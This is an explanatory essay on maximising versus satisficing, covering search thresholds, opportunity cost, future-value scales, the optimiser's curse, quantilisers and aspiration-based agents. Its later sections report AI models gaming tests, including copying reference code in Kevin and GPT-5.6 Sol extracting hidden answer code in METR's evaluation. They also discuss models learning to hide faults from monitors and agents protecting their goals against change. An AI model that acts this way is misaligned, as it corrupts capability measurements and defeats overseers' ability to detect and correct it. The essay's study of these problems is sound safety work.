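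### A threshold that can be calculated

In a search, the costs and the likely offers can determine the threshold. Suppose a seller gets offers for a house one at a time, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each offer costs her c to obtain, and she can keep looking as long as she likes.

Suppose she has an offer of r. Another look improves on it only if the next offer x is higher, and the improvement is then x – r. The chance of a higher offer is 1 – r, and the average improvement when one comes is half of that distance, (1 – r)/2. The expected gain from one more look is therefore

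(1 – r) × (1 – r)/2 = (1 – r)²/2

She should keep looking while this is greater than c and stop when it is less. The two are equal when

r = 1 – √(2c)

If c is 0.02, the threshold is 1 – √0.04 = 0.8. If c is 0.005, it is 1 – √0.01 = 0.9. (If c is more than 0.5, she should take whatever comes first.)

The table shows this for c = 0.02. A seller with threshold r looks at an average of 1/(1 – r) offers, and the offer they accept is worth (1 + r)/2 on average.

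| Threshold | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Average result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The agent who had to make two checks before taking the ferry was wrong to consider only one more look. This approach works for the seller because finding a better offer never makes looking again more worthwhile.

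The same rule applies at any scale. If offers range evenly from £200,000 to £300,000 and each look costs £2,000, the cost is again 0.02 of the range, so the threshold is four-fifths of the way up, at £280,000. Converting the prices into dollars, or adding a fixed bonus to every offer, would change the threshold but not which offers she should accept.

The threshold depends on the spread of offers. If they ranged only from £240,000 to £260,000, with the same £250,000 average and £2,000 cost per look, she should accept anything above about £251,000. Holding out is less useful when the best offers are only slightly better than the average. If the offers weren't evenly spread, she would need a different formula, but she should still stop when the expected improvement no longer covers the cost of another look.

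Schmidtz distinguishes a satisficer, who stops because an offer is good enough, from a subtle optimiser, who stops because further search isn't worth it. The two might accept the same offer, but the optimiser needs to know more. Someone who has no idea how offers are distributed can't calculate a figure like 0.8 and may have to start with a guess.

The formula also shows a problem with Slote's patient market. If the seller loses nothing by waiting, c is zero and the threshold is 1, which no offer will quite reach, so a seller who followed the rule would never sell. Schmidtz suspects that accepting an early offer seems sensible because turning one down is risky in real housing markets.

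A superintelligence could use far fewer resources for each look, but the threshold would rise slowly. Halving the distance between the threshold and the best possible offer requires cutting the resources used per look to a quarter.

### Opportunity cost

An action that does some good may still not be worth doing, because it uses resources that could do more good elsewhere. Its opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative the agent gives up, and its net value is its own value minus that cost. If the lifeboat crew sails north, it saves 10 lives but gives up the chance to save 12 by sailing south, so the net value is 10 – 12 = –2. Sailing south has an opportunity cost of 10 and a net value of +2.

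Opportunity cost therefore supplies a strict baseline. Unless there is a tie, only the best option has a positive net value. Net value doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is, but it does depend on which options are available. If the crew learned of a route that would save 15 people, the net value of sailing south would fall from +2 to –3, even though it would still save 12. With a second boat, one crew could go north and another south, so sailing north would no longer mean giving up the 12.

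Opportunity cost also helps explain where the c in the search formula comes from. A seller who spends an evening showing buyers round her house could have spent it on paid work or with her children. She can put a rough value on an hour and revise it.

For the same reason, a task can be worth an hour of a person's time but not an hour of a superintelligence's. Suppose sorting an archive is worth £1,000, and the superintelligence could use the hour to design a drug worth £1 million. Sorting the archive then has a net value of –£999,000. If the superintelligence could run an extra copy of itself for £10 to sort the archive, and the copy had nothing better to do, the net value would be £990.

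### Measuring the future in shares of the best

To judge how much an action improves the whole future, we need a scale that covers every possible future. MacAskill (2025) proposes one in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future has a value of 1. He defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, according to a well-informed forecast.

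Gambles determine the values in between. If getting a future for sure is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, that future's value is 0.3. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whose essay sets out this scale, call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5. A future worse than extinction has a negative value.

MacAskill uses this scale to compare two ways of improving the future. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe, and that if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Ensuring that the future is the best feasible one if humanity survives would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72.

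The second gain is 36 times as large. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival. But these figures measure only the size of each problem. MacAskill thinks the quality of the future is probably harder to improve than the chance of survival, and concludes that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which depends on whether value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live happy, free lives in a world without war or needless suffering. In one illustration, they give it a value of 0.8 if value has an upper limit and 0.0001 if it doesn't. The table repeats the calculation on the assumption that humanity will reach this utopia if it survives.

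| Value of the future if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best feasible future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (unbounded) | 0.00002 | 0.79992 | about 40,000 |
| 0.1 (MacAskill's example) | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.8 (bounded) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |

The unbounded figure is so low because the universe is so large. If twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good, a perfect civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value possible across the 20 billion galaxies humanity could affect.

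Common sense favours the view that value is bounded. *Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that, intuitively, a 0.1% chance of any future, however good, with extinction otherwise, is no better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most bounded views still set a very high standard. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution may be such a small part of the total that doubling what we contribute would still almost double the value of that contribution.

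If the bound applies only to humanity's contribution, the result depends on how we combine good and bad. Suppose we bound the total good and the total bad separately. One star system could then take us more than halfway to the upper bound if its people were happy, or to the lower bound if they were miserable. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars could therefore lose most of its value because of misery around one of them.

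We could avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit, but MacAskill and Moorhouse find one result of doing so implausible. Suppose a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by enough happy ones. The total would be zero, as for extinction, and adding one happy star system would make the future mostly great. They conclude that most plausible views make a mostly great future hard to reach, though they consider only views that can rank every pair of futures. If some futures can't be compared, as the courier couldn't compare driving with nursing, those futures may have no definite share of the best future's value.

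Using this unit to compare moral theories is also risky, because giving the best feasible future a value of 1 in every theory assumes that the stakes are equally high under all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this scale, that discovery would have cut an unbounded theory's influence on a choice with effects of a known size to less than a billionth of what it had been, because the theory's best future had become so much bigger. They find this absurd, and show that other ways of comparing theories can reverse a choice between a safe option and an ambitious one.

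Even with a share of 0.0001, a common-sense utopia would be wonderful for the people living in it and far better than extinction. The share measures how much better the future could have been.

### Whether a superintelligence would reject a worthless goal

So far we have asked whether an action serves a given scale of value. Moral realists believe that some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone thinks, and some of them think a sufficiently intelligent agent would also notice if it had the wrong scale. They argue that a machine devoted to making paperclips would eventually realise that its goal isn't worth pursuing.

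Intelligence doesn't guarantee that an agent's goals are worth pursuing, according to Bostrom. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. On this view, a superintelligence could spend its existence counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which a machine can use for any goal.

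Realists often use an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Given a choice between an operation that causes 10 units of pain on Tuesday and one that causes 2 units on Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. He has made no error about the facts, yet his preference seems irrational. If he would recognize this with greater intelligence, then a machine that values paperclips might also realize they don't matter as it becomes more intelligent.

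Realists add that a superintelligence would reason well about mathematics and science, so it would be odd if it couldn't reason about value. Humans have questioned their evolved instincts, and a machine might do the same with goals it acquired in training.

Bostrom can accept that the man is irrational, as long as he could still be good at planning, and so intelligent in the relevant sense. Even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine might lack the ability to understand them, or have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. The example is also an imperfect guide to the paperclip machine, because the man will care about the pain when Tuesday comes, while the machine might never regret its choice.

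A machine might also avoid the reflection that realists expect to change it. Bostrom argues that most agents have a reason to protect their final goals. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips will probably make fewer if it stops wanting to. *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly argues that a human dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, or might choose not to learn it in case the knowledge changed his preferences.

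The two sides measure worth differently. When Bostrom predicts what a machine will do, he uses the machine's own utility function, which may assign great value to a million paperclips. The realist uses a scale that applies to every agent, and on that scale the paperclips may be worth nothing. Both can be right about this, but they still disagree about whether becoming more intelligent would lead a machine to replace its own scale with the realist's. Moral realism alone doesn't settle this, because a moral claim can be true without changing what an agent wants.

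Bostrom notes that an agent may have reason, by its own standards, to delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes too many resources and it is very unlikely to matter. Suppose a preference about the colour of paperclips would gain a machine 1,000 units of utility if it ever had to choose between colours, but the chance of that is one in a million. The preference is then worth 0.001 units on average. If the memory that stores it could instead be used to make paperclips worth 0.01 units, the machine would do better to delete the preference.

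## Whether a machine should aim at the maximum

A machine that deletes a preference to free some memory acts as though even a little memory has a better use. A machine that aims at the maximum treats all its resources this way. But we can judge a machine by the maximum without building one that pursues it. An inspector might compare a delivery firm's routes with the shortest possible ones, even if the firm's software stops at the first route within 2% of the proven lower limit on length.

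An optimiser with limited resources stops thinking about a problem when more thought isn't worth the resources it would take, but it can then use those resources for something else. Suppose software runs a courier firm and aims to maximise the share of parcels that arrive on time. When 99% of them do, it can still buy spare vans and rent faster computers to reach 99.9%. It keeps pursuing better results as long as it predicts one whose drawbacks are acceptable by its own measure. If that measure leaves out noise, the software ignores the disturbance caused by sending vans down a quiet street at 4 a.m.

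A machine with a modest goal may still put great effort into it. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* mentions a machine with a limited desire for paperclips that obsessively counts the ones it already has. Each count makes it slightly more certain that it has enough, so it always has a reason to count again.

### Whether capable machines become maximisers

Some theorists expect capable machines to act as maximisers whatever their designers intend, because any other behaviour wastes resources. Suppose a hospital spends £100,000 to save one life on one ward but refuses to spend £20,000 a life on another. It could save five people instead of one by moving the money. To avoid all such waste, it would have to act as if it had a single exchange rate between pounds and lives. According to coherence arguments, which extend this reasoning to risks and circular preferences, an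 agent that never wastes anything will behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that an agent can avoid such losses without ranking every pair of options. The courier who couldn't compare driving with nursing avoided them by refusing any job worse than the first.

Even if coherence arguments succeed, they don't show that a machine will seek more resources. A machine that only flashes a light maximises a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which the light keeps flashing and 0 to all others. It wastes nothing by that standard and has no use for money. To show that machines will seek resources, the arguments need a further assumption about which goals machines will have.

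*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that many different goals would tend to lead an agent to seek power. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice of nine. If an agent's favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the ten, the agent will take the second door nine times out of ten. Designers don't pick goals at random, so this result doesn't directly predict what a particular machine will do, but it is a reason to choose goals carefully.

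Heylighen, who also thinks maximisation is uncomputable, argues that real intelligence doesn't pursue a single goal. Animals and people have many values that hold one another in check, and language models pick up similar values from human writing. On this view, a model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. The argument is plausible for a model answering an ordinary request, but less reassuring for one that developers have trained hard to get a high score. Heylighen himself warns that stronger pressure towards one measure makes a system more likely to exploit loopholes.

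### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can go wrong even if the machine has the right goal and its estimates are correct on average. Suppose 100 unfamiliar options are all truly worth 0, and the machine's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate has a 2.3% chance of being more than 2 too high, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of them is. The machine will therefore probably choose an option that it overestimates by more than 2.

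The last column of the table shows what happens if the machine can also take a familiar option that it knows is worth exactly 1.

| Unfamiliar options | Average highest estimate | Average true value of the choice, with a sure 1 available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

With one unfamiliar option, the machine wrongly chooses it 16% of the time. With 100, it almost always chooses a worthless one over the sure 1, so considering more options makes its choice worse.

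James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The curse is less harmful when all the estimates are equally reliable and the options differ in true value. In that case, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though it will probably be worth less than estimated.

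### When the goal itself is wrong

Measuring more precisely reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the machine is measuring the wrong thing. Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. Heylighen's example is that judging scientists by how many papers they publish encourages them to split their results into fragments.

Language models provide a simple way to study this. In "best-of-n" sampling, a model writes n answers to a question and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an answer that scores 0.95 or less is worth exactly its score. The remaining 5% of answers fool the scorer and are worth nothing. The average true value of the winning answer is then

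n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹

| Answers compared | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Comparing four answers gives the best result. With 100, the winner will almost certainly be a worthless answer that the scorer overrates. If the top 5% of answers by score were worth 0.95 instead of 0, the scorer would still overrate them, but comparing more answers would always help. More selection does harm only when the highest-scoring answers are worse than some lower-scoring ones.

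In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that for best-of-n and some similar methods, the average true value changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. They call a rise followed by a fall "inevitable", but their theorem also allows the value to keep rising, keep falling, or fall and then rise.

They also study softer rules that favour high scores without always taking the highest. One such rule multiplies an answer's original probability by e raised to the power λ × score, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. As λ increases, the average true value changes at the rate

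Cov(true value, score)

This covariance is positive if, among the answers the rule now favours, those with higher scores tend to be truly better. More pressure helps while the covariance is positive and does harm once it is negative.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small scoring models to imitate a better one, whose scores they treated as the true ones. They used the small models to choose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true score of the chosen answer rose and then collapsed as the small model compared more answers. A softer rule with a well-chosen λ reached the peak without the collapse, but a designer needs some examples with true scores to choose λ this way. When the small model consistently gave worse answers higher scores, the best policy was to ignore it.

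### Machines that cheat on their tasks

Developers meet the same problem when they train models on tasks that a computer can check. *Kevin* (2025) describes training language models to write fast programs for graphics chips. A small model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. When the model couldn't write a correct program, these copies were probably the only attempts that earned a reward, so training strongly reinforced them. A more capable model also cheated: it improved the easy parts of a program and left the important part unchanged. The developers then gave zero reward to any answer that used certain functions from the original software.

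*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses simple grid worlds and suggests that such failures are a structural result of capable models optimising imperfect measures. Grid worlds make it easy to see what went wrong but are a weak guide to how often larger systems will cheat. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that training runs that led to cheating changed direction much more than clean runs. Keeping training updates close to the directions of a clean run delayed cheating on mathematical tasks.

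Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a system is. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

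METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
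|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats, so the results don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol pursues high scores in every setting. Still, a score can differ by a factor of more than 20 depending on whether cheating counts as success.

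Even a falling rate of detected cheating could be misleading. METR was somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour was easy to see, but warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. Training a model until monitors stop detecting cheating also rewards it for evading the monitors.

### Quantilisers

One way to limit such failures is to optimise less. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, for a machine called a quantiliser. It starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q (the best tenth if q is 0.1), in proportion to their original probabilities.

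No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If D(a) is an action's original probability and Q(a) is its probability under the quantiliser, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

A quantiliser takes each action with at most 1/q times its probability under the trusted distribution, so its expected harm is also at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose the trusted distribution is based on what people do, and they take a disastrous action once in 10,000 cases. If that action does 1,000 units of harm and their other actions do none, their expected harm is 0.1, and a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has an expected harm of at most 1. A maximiser that mistakenly ranks the disastrous action first will take it every time, so its expected harm is 1,000.

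Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows how the guarantee depends on what the designers left out of the goal. If the omitted effects can be very bad but their benefits are limited, quantilising gives the best guarantee. If they can be very good but their harms are limited, either copying people or maximising gives a better one. If neither the harms nor the benefits are limited, only copying people gives any guarantee.

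Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with faulty goals. In one, a program earned points at each step for how far to the right a car was, although the real aim was to reach a finish line as quickly as possible. Maximisers exploited the faulty goals in all three tasks and did worse than quantilisers. But quantilisers clearly beat plain imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, where the best version used the top 1% of demonstrations. They did slightly worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, which was the only task where a theoretical guarantee applied to them.

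Choosing q is difficult because the designers can see the score but may not know the unmeasured harm. Suppose the top half of the trusted actions has an average score of 6, the top tenth has an average of 9, and the unmeasured harm of the whole distribution averages 0.5. The guaranteed value is 6 – 0.5/0.5 = 5 for the top half but only 9 – 0.5/0.1 = 4 for the top tenth. Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering q will seem to improve performance until the machine fails, perhaps suddenly.

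The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and the machine picks each from the top tenth, the disaster can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be without that selection. Quantilising whole plans would keep the limit at ten times, but the machine would choose each step less selectively.

How much protection a quantiliser offers depends on its trusted distribution. If the distribution gives every option the same weight, it offers little protection, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes quantilisers of this kind among the rules it studies. A quantiliser also has no special reason to build successors that are quantilisers. MIRI answers that a quantiliser will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

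*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a related design for dealing with faulty sensors. The agent explores every place it can reach, then picks at random among those with high observed rewards and stays there. If ten places are excellent and an eleventh only looks excellent because its sensor is broken, the agent has a 10/11 chance of a good result, while a maximiser might always choose the eleventh. The design works only if truly good places greatly outnumber faulty ones.

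Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n the model writes, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely. The 2025 experiments by Khalaf and colleagues are therefore also relevant to quantilisers. Even with a limit on how much more likely bad answers become, results can still get worse if those answers were fairly common to begin with.

### Satisficing machines

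A satisficing machine accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If any options do, the machine will take one of them, but the rule doesn't specify which. One acceptable option might be to build a maximiser with the same goal. Armstrong argues that this may be the easiest way for a machine that can rewrite itself to reach its threshold.

One of his readers supplied an example. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips. On a game show, she will get 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host will offer her 9, and if she refuses, she will get 10. If she remains a satisficer, she will accept the 9, so she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is too few. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, she will refuse the 9, so she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.

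Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole plan in advance. The plan "refuse the 9" meets her threshold, so she can adopt it and remain a satisficer. But she then acts just like a maximiser on the show, and in other cases she could still choose a dangerous plan that meets the threshold.

Another response is to make extra paperclips worthless. A machine that aims for an expected 9 paperclips would accept a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is 10. A machine whose utility stops rising at 9 paperclips would reject that gamble, but it is still a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, so it may go on counting its paperclips. Armstrong also considered requiring a machine to keep its expected utility above the threshold for ever, but the machine could do this by blinding itself to avoid bad news.

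*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simpler machine that learns which of several options pays enough. It values each option at

share of past choices × (average reward – threshold)

Suppose two options pay 0.6 and 0.4 on average. With a threshold of 0.5, the first option has a positive value and the second a negative one, and choosing the first again increases its lead. With a threshold of 0.9, both values are negative and choosing an option more often lowers its value, so the machine keeps switching. It chooses the first option about 62.5% of the time, for an average reward of 0.525. The model's developers find that the machine never settles on one option when the threshold is too high, and they examine ways to adjust the threshold as the machine learns.

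### Aspirations instead of maxima

A machine could also aim for a range of results without preferring more. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) let the user name a set of acceptable average totals on several measures, which they call an aspiration. One of their examples is buying ten oranges or apples, in any mixture, for at most one euro each.

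At each step, the machine freely chooses a candidate action. If that action would take the average outside the acceptable range, the machine randomizes between it and another action that would shift the average the other way. Suppose the target is 6, the candidate can lead to averages from 7 to 9, and another action can lead to averages from 1 to 5. The machine takes each action half the time, then sets a new target of 7 after the first or 5 after the second, so the overall average is 6.

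Dima and colleagues prove that the machine will meet the target if the target is achievable. Their proof assumes that the machine knows its environment, which has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. In a corrected version from February 2025, they mention preliminary experiments in which machines learned to meet a target for a single measure without being given a model of the environment.

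Many actions are compatible with the target, so the machine can choose among them with safety in mind. It might prefer actions close to those a person would take, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could make the future very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these safety measures, since doing so could go wrong in the same way as maximising any other goal.

A target for the average can still allow extreme results. A machine can meet a target of 6 by getting 0 half the time and 12 half the time, so Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions with less variation. The target doesn't protect anything it leaves out, and setting it at the highest achievable total would turn the machine into a maximiser. With a single measure, the planner also has to work out the highest and lowest achievable totals, so it may need to solve the maximisation problem even though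 it doesn't act on the answer.

### The maximiser's reply

A defender of maximising can say that these failures come from mistakes in the goal or the estimates. A machine with the right utility function would account for noise, risk and the chance that it was wrong. If searching for a better option takes time, the designer can write that into the goal too, as a commenter on *In praise of maximizing with some caveats* points out.

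The optimiser's curse is a good example. Suppose the true values of 100 unfamiliar options have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The machine should multiply each estimate by 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The highest estimate will average about 2.8, which shrinks to about 0.56, so the machine will usually choose the option that is certain to be worth 1. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a rougher correction for language models, lowering an answer's score if it is unlike the answers the scorer usually receives.

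*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts caution directly into the utility function. Its ideal agent puts waiting for a person's decision, telling the truth and keeping side effects small ahead of its task. Suppose telling the truth adds 12 to its utility, lying subtracts 12, side effects subtract at most 2, and the task adds or subtracts at most 10. With everything else equal, the worst result of telling the truth is 12 – 2 – 10 = 0 and the best result of lying is –12 + 10 = –2, so no success at the task can make a lie worthwhile.

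Under the conditions Carey describes, even quantilising is a form of maximising, because it gives the highest guaranteed value. The defender is therefore right that maximising the correct function can require caution. But someone has to write that function and supply the probabilities. If the agent's test for lying doesn't detect misleading half-truths, the weight of 12 won't prevent them, and a strong optimiser may find half-truths that a weaker one would miss.

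A designer who wants the best expected result may therefore build a machine that doesn't maximise. Suppose a maximiser would achieve 10 if its goal is right and –100 if it is wrong, while a quantiliser would achieve 7 or –5. The quantiliser has the higher expected result if the chance that the goal is wrong is more than 3/98, or about 3%. The machine could make this calculation itself only if the designer had given it a good estimate of that chance and of the harm a wrong goal would do.
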